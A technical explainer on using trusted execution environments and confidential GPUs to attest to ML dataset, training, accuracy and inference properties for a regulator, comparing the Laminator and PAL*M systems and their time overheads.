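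The server processor has to match the GPU. As of late 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for its confidential container software pairs the GPUs with AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, using SEV-SNP, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, using TDX. It includes no Arm processors.

Such a list doesn't cover everything on the market, though. Lenovo Press reports tests of confidential GPUs on a server with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC, which is newer than Genoa. Lenovo's list of tested combinations also specifies the firmware and GPU driver versions. NVIDIA warns in *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* that "support status changes quickly" and gives a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs as one validated example. A buyer should check the combination of processor, GPU, firmware and software it intends to use, because "supports confidential computing" on one component's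 data sheet is little evidence that the combination works.

NVIDIA's container software also requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same confidential virtual machine. This affects the cost, because a lender with an eight-GPU server can't reserve just one GPU for attested work. It has to dedicate the whole server, at least while the attested job runs.

The DGX Spark, a desktop computer, contains a Blackwell GPU but does not support confidential computing, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. A customer that must run a provider's model in protected hardware on its own premises will probably need a server instead.

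A prover can also rent the hardware from the large cloud companies instead of buying it. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support confidential GPUs. According to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), a news summary from July, Google had virtual machines with confidential RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in preview in all its regions, and planned to add TDX to another series of machines. A service in preview has not yet been released for general use, so a prover with a regulatory deadline may not want to depend on it.

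### Accelerators without a TEE

When Jang surveyed AI accelerators in early 2026, she found no built-in TEE on several widely used ones, namely Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and AMD's Instinct GPUs. She relied mostly on public documentation, so she could have missed an undocumented feature. A Google representative also told her at a workshop in October 2025 that the TPUs had no TEE, and that more demand might get the feature onto the roadmap.

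The gap affects some of the largest model providers. Jang notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia and TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs. A provider that trains partly on TPUs cannot get a proof of training in which every chip attests to its own part. It could still attest to the finished model's accuracy by running the test on confidential GPUs, if the model runs on them.

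If an accelerator has no native TEE support, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose attaching it to the processor's TEE as a fallback. One way is to use hardware features that let only the TEE reach the accelerator, for example by reserving the processor cores that may communicate with it. Another is to treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. They warn that the fallback is "not airtight", because data travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted and side-channel attacks may reveal them. They also require protection on the accelerator itself, including memory encryption and a way to disable debugging.

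Their paper is about keeping models and user data secret during inference. Property attestation has the additional problem that the accelerator signs nothing. The quote can cover what the virtual machine sent and got back, but the regulator has to trust that an unaltered accelerator did the work in between.

AMD's Instinct GPUs are a partial exception to the warning because they can connect to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, an AMD extension that sets up an encrypted and authenticated channel to devices. Jang treats this as a case of the fallback and repeats the warning about side channels. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic give unencrypted delivery as the specific reason for their warning, and that reason does not apply to an encrypted channel. Jang's more convincing objection is that the GPU has no protected area of its own, so everything depends on the processor's TEE and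 the link.

Researchers have also tried to use an untrusted GPU. In 2018, before confidential GPUs existed, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed Slalom, in which the TEE sends a neural network's matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU and checks the answers. This is worthwhile because checking a matrix product takes much less computation than producing it.

Say that a layer multiplies an input matrix $X$, with $b$ rows and $n$ columns, by an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$. The GPU returns a matrix $Y$ and claims that $Y = XW$. The TEE picks a secret random vector $r$ and tests whether

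$$X(Wr) = Yr$$

If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $Y$ passes the test with probability at most $1/p$. Computing the full product takes $bn^2$ multiplications. Because the weights stay the same during inference, the TEE can compute $Wr$ in advance, and the test then takes $2bn$ multiplications. With $b = 128$ and $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 1 million multiplications instead of 2.1 billion.

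Slalom can also hide the input. The TEE adds a random matrix $M$ to $X$ before sending it to the GPU, and later subtracts $MW$ from the result. It needs a new $M$ each time, and computing $MW$ takes as much work as the layer itself, so the TEE saves no work but can do it in advance, when it is less busy. A lender that uses its own GPU can skip the masking, because it has no reason to hide its data from its own machine and the regulator only needs to know that the answers are right.

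The remaining problems are harder to avoid. The steps between the matrix multiplications stay in the TEE, so data have to move between the TEE and the GPU at every layer. In training, the weights change after each step, so the TEE has to compute $Wr$ again each time. Training also normally uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors would make an exact test fail. Chantasantitam and colleagues reject outsourcing to a standard GPU because it adds significant overhead and, without further measures, would not protect the integrity of the measurements. Slalom's test is one such measure, but it was designed for inference.

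TEESlice, a 2023 proposal, divides a model so that the weights its owner wants to keep secret stay in the TEE, while a public part runs on the ordinary GPU. This reduces the overhead of protecting a model on a user's device. It does not show that the GPU computed its part correctly, so it cannot replace a confidential GPU in an accuracy attestation.

### What "compatible" hardware means

Hardware from any maker is compatible if the verifier can validate its attestations. For each maker, the verifier needs a root certificate, a program that can read its attestation format, and the reference values.

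Suppose 12 of 20 lenders use Intel processors, 8 use AMD, and all 20 use NVIDIA GPUs. The regulator would have to handle three types of attestation, and a twenty-first lender with the same hardware would not add another. NVIDIA publishes the certificates for its devices through NVIDIA Device Identity Services, a public website.

RFC 9334, published in January 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a common architecture for remote attestation known as RATS. An attester produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a relying party acts on the result. The architecture also covers composite devices, in which one component collects evidence from others, much as a confidential virtual machine does from its GPU. A regulator that checks quotes itself is both verifier and relying party. If it hires a company to check them, the company is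 the verifier and the regulator is only the relying party.

A companion standard from 2025, RFC 9711, defines the Entity Attestation Token, a signed set of claims in either JSON (text) or CBOR (compact binary). These claims can include the verifier's challenge, the hardware model and whether debugging is disabled. One token can contain another, which is useful when a virtual machine has to report on a GPU. But most claims are optional, and the standard does not supply the reference values.

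Chip makers have adopted the RATS architecture more readily than the Entity Attestation Token. In March 2026, NVIDIA published a reference design for running proprietary models. According to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), the design uses RATS procedures to attest to the processor and GPU together before releasing a model's decryption key. Arm based CCA's attestations on the token. Intel and AMD processors sign data structures that each company designed itself, so a regulator that can read one cannot automatically read the other.

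A verifier, such as a regulator, can use a checking service instead of writing software for every attestation format. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the GPU's report and the measurements from an AMD or Intel TEE with known good values. Intel's service, Trust Authority, became generally available for Google's Confidential Space in July 2026. A verifier that uses either service has to trust its verdict, and NVIDIA and Intel make hardware that their own services check.

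## How a prover produces an attestation

The lender now has a server with SGX and 100,000 customer records, and the regulator wants to know what share of the records describe women. Laminator, the software that Duddu and colleagues built, can produce an attestation of that share. Its measurer is a Python script that uses PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

### Counting the records on SGX

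Laminator runs the script on Gramine, a compatibility layer for SGX. Before the first run, the lender writes a manifest that lists the files the enclave may open. Gramine hashes the files that the manifest marks as trusted, and the hashes become part of the enclave's measurement. Gramine checks these files again whenever the enclave opens them, so the lender's administrators can't swap in a different script later.

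The script and PyTorch belong on the trusted list, but the customer table does not. Otherwise every new table would change the enclave's measurement, and the endorser would have to certify the same script again. The script instead treats the table as an input and measures it during the run:

1. **Load and hash.** The script reads the table into the enclave's memory and hashes the contents as they arrive.
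2. **Count.** It finds 41,000 women among the 100,000 records in memory.
3. **Write the result.** It writes a short text in JSON, a common format for structured data, with the name of the property, the share of women and the hash of the table.
4. **Hash the result.** It hashes this text and puts the hash in the user data field, the part of an SGX quote that the enclave's own code can fill.
5. **Sign.** Intel's quoting enclave signs the quote, which now contains both the measurement of the script and the hash of the result.

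The last two steps take little programming. According to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the application writes its data to a special file, which makes the processor generate a report, and then reads the quote from a second file.

The script must read the table only once. If it hashed the file on disk and then reopened it to count, the lender's operating system could supply one table for the hash and another for the count, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Laminator prevents this by replacing Python's usual file-opening function with one that loads and hashes the file in a single pass, so all later steps use the copy in protected memory. For a dataset spread over many files, Laminator can check each file against a list of hashes, and one short measurement then represents the whole collection.

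The lender sends the regulator the JSON text and the quote. If someone changes 41 to 45 in the text, its hash no longer matches the one in the quote. The lender could instead write a script that always reports 45 percent and run it in a genuine enclave. The hardware would sign that result, but the quote would contain that script's measurement, which no endorser has certified.

Duddu and colleagues tried this on 1994 US census data, among other datasets. They attested the distribution of race and of sex, both overall and separately for people above and below an income threshold. The separate distributions would be useful to the loan regulator, because women can make up 41 percent of a dataset but only 10 percent of the approved applicants in it, and a model trained on that data may learn to refuse women.

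### The general pattern

Duddu and colleagues describe all their attestations in one form, which has four parts:

- **Input:** $i_1, i_2, \ldots$
- **Computation:** $o_1, o_2, \ldots \leftarrow f(i_1, i_2, \ldots)$
- **Output:** $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ and $\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{att}}\big(\text{AttX},\; g(i_1, i_2, \ldots, o_1, o_2, \ldots)\big)$
- **Assertion:** $P(i_1, i_2, \ldots, o_1, o_2, \ldots)$

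The function $f$ is the computation, such as counting or training, and may involve random choices. AttX is a label for the type of attestation. The function $g$ selects what the signature covers, usually hashes of the datasets and models and the unhashed results. The assertion $P$ is the statement the verifier may rely on.

The mechanism should sign only if the assertion holds. The hardware signs whatever the enclave puts in the user data field, so the endorser has to check that the script reaches the signing step only after doing the computation.

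Laminator's four enclaves produce six types of attestation.

| Attestation | Enclave | Inputs | What the signature covers | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Dataset | Training data | The distribution, hash of the data | The data have this distribution |
| Proof of training | Training | Training data, model architecture, training configuration | Hashes of all three inputs and of the model | Training on these inputs produced this model |
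| Accuracy | Metric | Model, test data | Hashes of both, accuracy | The model has this accuracy on these data |
| Fairness | Metric | Model, test data with a sensitive attribute | Hashes of both, fairness metric | The metric has this value on these data |
| Robustness | Metric | Model, test data, size of the alterations | Hashes of the model and the altered data, accuracy | The model has this accuracy on the altered data |
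| Input-model-output | Inference | Model, one query | Hashes of the model, query and answer | The model gave this answer to this query |

For accuracy, the metric enclave runs the model on each of the $N$ test records and computes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{M}(x) = y\big]$$

where $x$ is a record, $y$ the correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the loan model is right about 4,550 of 5,000 test applicants, its accuracy is 91 percent.

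Duddu and colleagues use demographic parity as their example of a fairness metric. It compares how often the model gives a certain answer to two groups:

$$\big|\,P(\mathcal{M}(X)=0 \mid S=0) - P(\mathcal{M}(X)=0 \mid S=1)\,\big|$$

Let 0 mean a refusal and let $S$ record the applicant's sex. If the model refuses 30 percent of women and 22 percent of men, the metric is 0.08. The enclave can compute any other fairness metric in the same way, so the regulator should choose the metric in advance. Otherwise, a lender could compute ten metrics and attest only to the one that makes its model look fairest.

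Attesting to a model's robustness takes two steps. An enclave first alters the test records within a limit $\varepsilon$ to mislead the model, and attests to the result. It then measures the model's accuracy on the altered records. A model may withstand small alterations but fail on larger ones, so the verifier needs to know $\varepsilon$ to interpret the robustness score. The enclave therefore includes a hash of $\varepsilon$ in its outputs.

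An input-model-output attestation covers a single answer. A refused applicant can use it to confirm that the refusal came from the attested model, and the lender can't later deny giving that answer. Requesting a hardware quote for every decision would be slow compared with the decision itself, so the inference enclave can instead create a signing key pair when it starts, obtain one quote that covers the public key, and sign each answer with the secret key. It can also put several answers under one signature.

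Hashes protect confidential data less well when there are few possible values. A loan decision is either "approved" or "refused", so anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and find the match. Adding a secret random value to the answer before hashing it would prevent this guessing, but the definition in *LAMINATOR* doesn't include one. The omission matters if the lender publishes the attestation, but not if only the applicant receives it.

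Adding a new type of attestation requires only a new script and an endorser's certificate for it. Duddu and colleagues say this works for any property that a programmer can express in Python. For example, a lender could show that it trained its model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any one record. Duddu and colleagues leave properties of the running machine, such as its GPUs' carbon emissions, to future work.

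### From a dataset to a single decision

A single attestation is often not much use. For example, an applicant who knows that a refusal came from a certain model still doesn't know whether the model is any good. A verifier can combine attestations when the same hash appears in more than one of them. The table shows a chain of attestations for the loan model, with invented four-character hashes.

| Statement | Signed in or by | Hashes it contains |
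|---|---|---|
| 41 percent of the records describe women | Dataset enclave | Dataset a3f1 |
| Training on this dataset produced this model | Training enclave | Dataset a3f1, model 7c20 |
| The model is right in 91 percent of test cases | Metric enclave | Model 7c20, test set e95b |
| This is a recognised test for loan models | Outside organisation | Test set e95b |
| This application led to this answer | Inference enclave | Model 7c20, application 18d4, answer b6aa |

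From these five statements, the regulator can conclude that the refusal came from a model that was right in 91 percent of cases on a recognised test, and that 41 percent of the people in the model's training data were women. Without the third statement, the regulator would know where the model came from but not how well it works.

An outside party has to make the fourth statement because the metric enclave will score the model on any file it receives. The lender could write 5,000 very easy applications and truthfully attest to an accuracy of 99 percent. Duddu and colleagues mention Hugging Face and CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, as organisations that could certify test sets. These organisations might certify that a dataset is of good quality or only certify its name, so that a verifier can recognise the hash as that of a well-known benchmark.

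A measurer can check some of the requirements for a suitable test by computation. For instance, a test set should not share records with the training data, and a measurer could compare the two and attest that they don't overlap. But someone has to judge whether the 5,000 applicants resemble the people who will apply for loans, and the regulator has to trust whoever makes that judgement.

### What language models add

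To make the model that reads applicants' letters, the lender fine-tuned Llama 3.1, whose parameters Meta publishes, meaning it continued the training on its own letters. This model needs a GPU, so the lender uses PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues that runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100.

When the hypervisor creates the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module measures its contents. When the initiator's request arrives, the measurer hashes the inputs, does the work on the processor and GPU, and hashes the outputs. It passes the name of the operation, the initiator's challenge, the input hashes and the output hashes to the hardware for the quote. The field for this data is 64 bytes, according to Phala's *get attestation*, a guide to quotes from confidential virtual machines. It fits only two hashes of the usual 32 bytes, so a longer list has to be hashed again.

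If the operation uses the GPU, the measurements also include a token with the GPU's own attestation. A lender that connects an ordinary GPU can't supply this token, and the verifier will notice that it is missing.

Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the tokenizer along with the model. A tokenizer converts text into the numbers that a language model works with, and changing it can change the model's answers even if every parameter stays the same. They also define attestations for three operations that *LAMINATOR* does not cover.

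**Fine-tuning.** The measurer hashes the original model, the tokenizer, the training configuration, the letters and the resulting model. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If the lender starts from an existing adapter, the measurer hashes that too. The attestation shows that the resulting model came from the original model and the letters. In tests, Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and two smaller models on about 52,000 instructions with matching responses.

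**Quantization.** A lender may quantize a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it takes up less memory. The quantized model has a different hash, so the chain of attestations would end at the original model without a further attestation, a proof of quantization, to connect the two. The original model's accuracy score does not carry over, because rounding the parameters can make the model worse, so the lender should evaluate the quantized model separately.

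**Chat sessions.** A language model's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest question. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the history before question $q$, the answer is

$$r = \mathcal{M}\big(\mathcal{M}_{tok}(\mathcal{H} \,\|\, q)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{tok}$ is the tokenizer and $\|$ joins two texts. The signature covers hashes of the question, the answer, the model, the tokenizer and the session history, now including the latest exchange. Suppose a loan officer first instructs the model to be suspicious of people who rent their homes and then asks about an applicant. An attestation of the last question alone would leave out the instruction. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers may want to accept only session attestations, since these make it harder for a prover to select favourable answers.

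Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Tamarin confirmed that an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the disk and the network can't learn the signing key or get a verifier to accept a quote with a false result. The model represents the computation as an abstract function, so the proof covers the exchange of messages but doesn't rule out bugs in the Python code. The model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit.

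An attacker might get in through a bug in the software inside the virtual machine. In the 2026 thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, Chantasantitam warns that existing TEE-based attestations can't detect an attacker who, after the system has been measured, loads a malicious model or corrupts the parameters in memory. Chantasantitam's proposal, EVOLVE, changes the machine-learning program so that its memory accesses pass through a monitor, which checks that only the correct part of the program modifies the output. Chantasantitam tested EVOLVE on TDX with a program that chooses which of several classifiers should answer a query, a much smaller workload than running a language model.

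### Datasets on an untrusted disk

Laminator loads a whole dataset into protected memory before using it. PAL\*M can do this too, but standard training software usually leaves large datasets on disk and fetches each record when needed. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, fetching records this way reduced the memory used for the dataset from 2.74 GB to 0.04 GB.

The lender controls the disk, so if the measurer hashed the whole file before training, the lender could replace records between the two steps. The measurer therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Two honest runs on the same letters would give different hashes, and neither would match the hash in the lender's other attestations.

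A multiset hash solves this problem. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but an item can appear more than once. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced hash functions for such collections in 2003. These functions turn a collection of any size into a short string and can update the string as new items arrive. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a version based on multiplication:

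$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b \in B} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $M$ is the multiset, not a model, $B$ is the set of all possible records, and $M_b$ is the number of times record $b$ appears in $M$. The function $h$ turns each record into a number, and the multiplication is modulo a large prime. A record that doesn't appear has $M_b = 0$ and contributes a factor of 1, so the measurer only needs to multiply the numbers for the records it reads.

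For example, suppose there are three letters A, B and C with $h(A) = 5$, $h(B) = 8$ and $h(C) = 12$, and the prime is 23. After each multiplication, the measurer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Order of reading | After one letter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The intermediate values differ, but the result is always 20. If the disk supplies A twice and never B, the result is $5^2 \times 12 = 300$, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. With a prime as small as 23, a cheat could easily find another collection of letters that also gives 20. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a 2,048-bit prime, which should make finding a matching collection as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently at that size.

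### Why each record is hashed with its index

Ignoring the order creates a new weakness. Suppose the training program requests the letters in the random order 3, 1, 2. The lender's disk could supply them in a different order, and the product would still be 20 because the program would have read the same three letters. The lender could use this to train the model on all the women's letters first, for example. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that reordering can affect a model's fairness.

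The measurer therefore joins each record to the index it requested and hashes the two together. Suppose the hashes for the correct pairs are $h(A|1) = 3$, $h(B|2) = 10$ and $h(C|3) = 7$. Their product is 210, which leaves a remainder of 3 in whatever order the program requests the records. If the disk returns C for letter 1 and A for letter 3, the measurer hashes different pairs. With $h(C|1) = 9$ and $h(A|3) = 6$, the product is $9 \times 10 \times 6 = 540$, and the remainder is 11 instead of 3.

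This method exposes tampering only after the program has read all the records, so a long training run may finish before anyone discovers that its data were wrong. It also requires the program to read every record exactly once, so a program that makes three passes over the letters would have to compute a separate product for each pass.

For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of individual records in pairs until one hash remains. A program can then check any record against this final hash, but the number of steps per check grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, reaching about 17 for 100,000 records.

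### Reconnecting the chain

Language models also complicate the link between a dataset and a model because they don't train directly on the original text. Chantasantitam and colleagues converted their training text to tokens and joined these into sequences of 1,024. The lender can count women in the original letters but can hardly do so in the sequences, where one letter may run into the next. The attested share of women then describes a different dataset from the one in the proof of fine-tuning. The two datasets may also have different types of hash.

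Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, shows how two further attestations close these gaps. Applied to the lender's letters, the chain is as follows:

1. **Distribution.** 41 percent of the letters in the dataset with ordinary hash $h(D)$ come from women.
2. **Preprocessing.** An agreed program turned the dataset with hash $h(D)$ into one with hash $h(D_{pre})$.
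3. **Binding.** The ordinary hash $h(D_{pre})$ and the multiset hash $\mathrm{MSH}(D_{pre})$ belong to the same data.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Training on the data with hash $\mathrm{MSH}(D_{pre})$ produced the model.

The regulator needs to know what the preprocessing program does. Such programs often remove damaged or very short texts, and one that removed most of the women's letters would still yield a valid proof of preprocessing. The 41 percent figure would then be true of the original letters but not of the training data. An endorser should check whether the program drops any records, or the lender should recount after filtering the letters and before converting them to tokens.

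### Models already trained outside a TEE

A lender that trained a model outside a TEE can attest to the model's accuracy, but not to its training. An accuracy attestation takes the model as an input, so the enclave can hash and test any model file it receives. In a proof of training, the model is an output, and the enclave can attest to its origin only because it ran the training itself.

A measurer could sign a statement that an old model was trained on an old dataset, but it would only be repeating the lender's claim. It could also train a new model on the old dataset and compare the two models' hashes. These would almost certainly differ, because training usually starts from random parameters and reads the data in random order. Even if the lender had recorded these random choices, small rounding differences between processors could change the final parameters, and any change gives a different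 hash. Duddu and colleagues cite a training scheme by Srivastava and others that reduces these discrepancies between types of hardware. With such a scheme, the enclave might reproduce the old model exactly, but it would have to repeat the whole training run.

Retraining produces a model with a new hash, so the lender has to repeat its accuracy, fairness and robustness attestations, and perhaps its own internal tests. This takes little work for a model trained on 100,000 table rows but much more for a language model. A lender that expects a regulator to ask about training data should therefore arrange access to a TEE before it starts training.

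The lender cannot afford to retrain the published Llama model, but it can fine-tune the model inside a TEE and attest to the fine-tuning. The proof includes the hash of the original model, and Meta could issue a certificate confirming that this hash belongs to the model it published. The regulator then knows how the lender trained the model on its letters but has no proof of what Meta trained it on. Similarly, if a provider moves a half-finished training run into a TEE, the proof covers only the second half.

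### Training on many machines

The current systems are restricted to a single processor and GPU, which Asokan lists as a limitation. Developers of large models spread training over many GPUs in many servers. Under PAL\*M, the model's parameters must also fit in the GPU's memory, unless the prover does the extra work of hashing them from disk as well.

The multiset hash would help with distributed training. Each server could hash the records it reads, and multiplying the results would give the hash of the whole dataset. In the three-letter example, one server might read A and C and get $3 \times 7 = 21$, while another reads B and gets 10. Their product is 210, which again leaves a remainder of 3. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that each server could then return a proof for its own part of the data.

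But the combined hash shows only that the servers together read all the records. During training, the servers constantly exchange parameter updates, and false updates can spoil the model, as they can in federated learning. A proof of training would have to cover these exchanges and show that every server ran the agreed program. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. The open problems they name are the complexity of verification, the corruption of individual servers, and resilience against servers that behave arbitrarily.

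## How much time attestation adds

To attest to a result, the measurer hashes the inputs and outputs and requests a quote. The rest of the run, such as loading the data and training the model, would happen anyway, so its time is the baseline. The extra work should take about a second for the lender's customer table, but it can take hours for text that a program reads from disk.

### Small models in an SGX enclave

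Duddu and colleagues timed Laminator on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and 512 GB of memory. They trained a smaller and a larger model on each of three datasets (the census records, small photographs of faces, and film reviews). The models have between 12,000 and 15 million parameters, far fewer than a language model.

| Attestation | Added time | Added time as a share of the baseline |
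|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | 36 ms to 1.14 s | 0.36 to 2.05% |
| Proof of training | 24 ms to 1.39 s | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy | 33 ms to 1.27 s | At most 0.35% |
| One answer from a model | 29 to 127 ms | 40 to 3,955% |

The quote took 17 to 32 milliseconds in all of these tests. Hashing time grows with the amount of data, from 6 milliseconds for 2 MB of census records to 1.1 seconds for 100 MB of photographs. The lender's 100,000 records of one kilobyte each also total 100 MB, hence the estimate of about a second.

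Training the larger film-review model took 59 hours, and attestation added 0.12 seconds. But the smallest census model answers a query in 0.75 milliseconds, so the 29.67 milliseconds that attestation adds are a 3,955 percent increase, making the answer take about 40 times as long.

The low percentages for data distribution depend on how much preparation the data needed. In the census test, preparation took 9.9 of the 10 seconds, while counting the records by sex took 4 milliseconds. If the records had been ready to use, loading them, counting them by sex and saving the result would have taken about 34 milliseconds, and the 36 milliseconds for attestation would have more than doubled the total. A lender that runs this count once a year wouldn't notice an extra 36 milliseconds in either case, so the absolute time is often more informative than the percentage.

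### Language models with a confidential GPU

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on the same type of processor, with an H100. Their largest dataset was BookCorpus, which has 74 million records of text from unpublished novels.

The time attestation added depended mostly on where the data were stored. When the whole corpus was in protected memory, an ordinary hash of it took 3 seconds. Computing the distribution of an attribute over the corpus then took 339.16 minutes with attestation and 339.09 without. Training GPT-2 took 401.65 minutes with attestation and 401.60 without.

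When the data stayed on disk, the measurer had to add each record to a multiset hash as the program read it, which was much slower. The table shows the times with the data on disk. Quantization uses no dataset, so almost all of its added time comes from hashing the model before and after.

| Task | Baseline | With attestation | Overhead as published | Added time as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
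| Distribution over the full corpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% | 73.9% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of the corpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.09% | 2.1% |
| Quantizing Llama 3.1 | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.81% | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% | 12.6% |
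| One question to Llama 3.1 | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.43% | 197.9% |
| A session of 50 questions to Llama 3.1 | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% | 12.8% |

The quote and the GPU's attestation together took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. That is longer than Laminator's 30 milliseconds but negligible in a run of several hours.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report a maximum fine-tuning overhead of 2.27 percent, for the model Phi-4-Mini. But their times for that model, 170.48 minutes with attestation and 168.16 without, give an overhead of only 1.4 percent. Among the reported overheads that match the published times, Gemma's is the highest.

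A prover with enough protected memory should load the dataset into it. In a virtual machine with 128 GB of memory, leaving the book corpus on disk reduced memory use for the distribution task only from 5.47 to 4.33 GB, and the attested run took four hours longer.

### Why the published percentages are not comparable

Laminator's percentages divide the added time by the baseline, while PAL\*M's divide it by the total time, which includes the added time. The second method gives lower figures and can never reach 100 percent. If $s$ is the share of the total, the share of the baseline is

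$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For the distribution over the book corpus, attestation took 42.5 percent of the total time, so it made the task take about 74 percent longer ($0.425 / 0.575 \approx 0.74$). The difference between the two measures is small for training, at 5.6 against 5.9 percent, but large for single answers, where Laminator's 3,955 percent would be 97.5 percent by PAL\*M's method.

In the abstract of PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues claim an overhead below 11 percent for common operations, which they say include model evaluation and chat sessions. Their tables show up to 11.24 percent for evaluation and 11.39 percent for a chat session. Relative to the baseline, both are close to 13 percent. The overhead is still moderate, but a prover should plan for 13 percent instead of 11.

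Laminator makes a more serious error in reporting the overhead of software signing, which it understates by a factor of 100. With this method, the inference enclave signs answers in software with its own key instead of requesting a quote for each one. For the smallest model, this reduces the added time to 0.88 milliseconds on a baseline of 0.75. Laminator gives the overhead as 1.17 percent, but 0.88 divided by 0.75 is 1.17, or 117 percent. The whole row has the same mistake, so its printed range of 0.17 to 1.17 percent should be 17 to 117 percent. Software signing is still a large improvement on 3,955 percent, but the added time isn't negligible.

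### Why simple tasks have the highest overhead

PAL\*M's multiset hash takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program then does with the record. Training GPT-2 involved 572,200 records at 2.44 milliseconds each:

$$572{,}200 \times 2.44\ \text{ms} \approx 1{,}396\ \text{s} \approx 23.3\ \text{min}$$

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 23.86 minutes of hashing in total, so the records account for nearly all of it.

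A general formula shows when this matters. Let $N$ be the number of records, $w$ the time the program spends working on each one, $m$ the time to hash each one, and $f$ the fixed cost of hashing the model and obtaining the quote. If hashing and working do not overlap, the added time as a share of the baseline is

$$\frac{f + Nm}{Nw} = \frac{m}{w} + \frac{f}{Nw}$$

With many records the last term becomes small, and the overhead is roughly $m/w$. The next table gives the work per record for tasks that read from disk, which is each baseline divided by the number of records. The last two tasks ran on eight processor cores at once, so their baselines are divided by the number of records that one core handled.

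| Task | Work per record | Hashing per record | Added time as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation test, Llama 3.1 | 2,416 ms | 2.34 ms | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | 299 ms | 2.36 ms | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 42 ms | 2.44 ms | 5.9% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 | 17 ms | 2.29 ms | 12.6% |
| Preprocessing | 2.6 ms | 2.57 ms | 60.4% |
| Distribution | 2.2 ms | 2.54 ms | 73.9% |

For the distribution task, $m/w$ would predict an overhead above 100 percent. Each core spent 393 minutes hashing, but the run took only 245 minutes longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that the software can fetch records ahead of time, so some of the hashing happens alongside other work. The opposite can happen with a GPU, which may have to wait for data while the processor is hashing.

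With a single query, $N$ is 1 and the fixed time dominates. In the single-question test, hashing takes 27 seconds, most of it spent on the 15 GB Llama 3.1. The quote takes under a second in that test, but it accounts for nearly all of the attestation time for Laminator's smallest model.

If the lender has 100,000 letters on disk, hashing them all takes about four minutes. That adds little to a fine-tuning run of several hours, but it could double the time needed to count the women among the applicants.

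### Ways to reduce the cost

Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting to several queries from one client as a batch. If a quote takes 30 milliseconds and covers 100 loan decisions, it adds 0.3 milliseconds per decision. Batching suits a bank branch that submits applications in bulk better than an applicant waiting for one answer.

Attesting a signing key once and signing each answer with it is faster than producing a quote for every answer. In Laminator's tests, signing took 0.2 to 5 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 for a quote. This saves little if hashing accounts for most of the added time. For the smaller face-recognition model, hashing the model and the query took 63 milliseconds, so replacing the quote reduced the overhead only from 40 to 30 percent.

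An enclave that keeps a model in protected memory doesn't need to hash it again for each query. In PAL\*M, hashing took 27.2 seconds for one question to Llama 3.1 and 28.3 seconds for a chat session of 50 questions, because all 50 used the same model hash.

**Reusing dataset attestations.** A proof of distribution or preprocessing remains valid for every later use of the same dataset. If a prover trains ten models on the book corpus, the 245 extra minutes for the distribution proof average about 25 minutes per model. The prover can also reuse the proof of binding, which links a dataset's ordinary hash to its multiset hash and took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of the corpus. If even one record changes, the prover must generate these proofs again.

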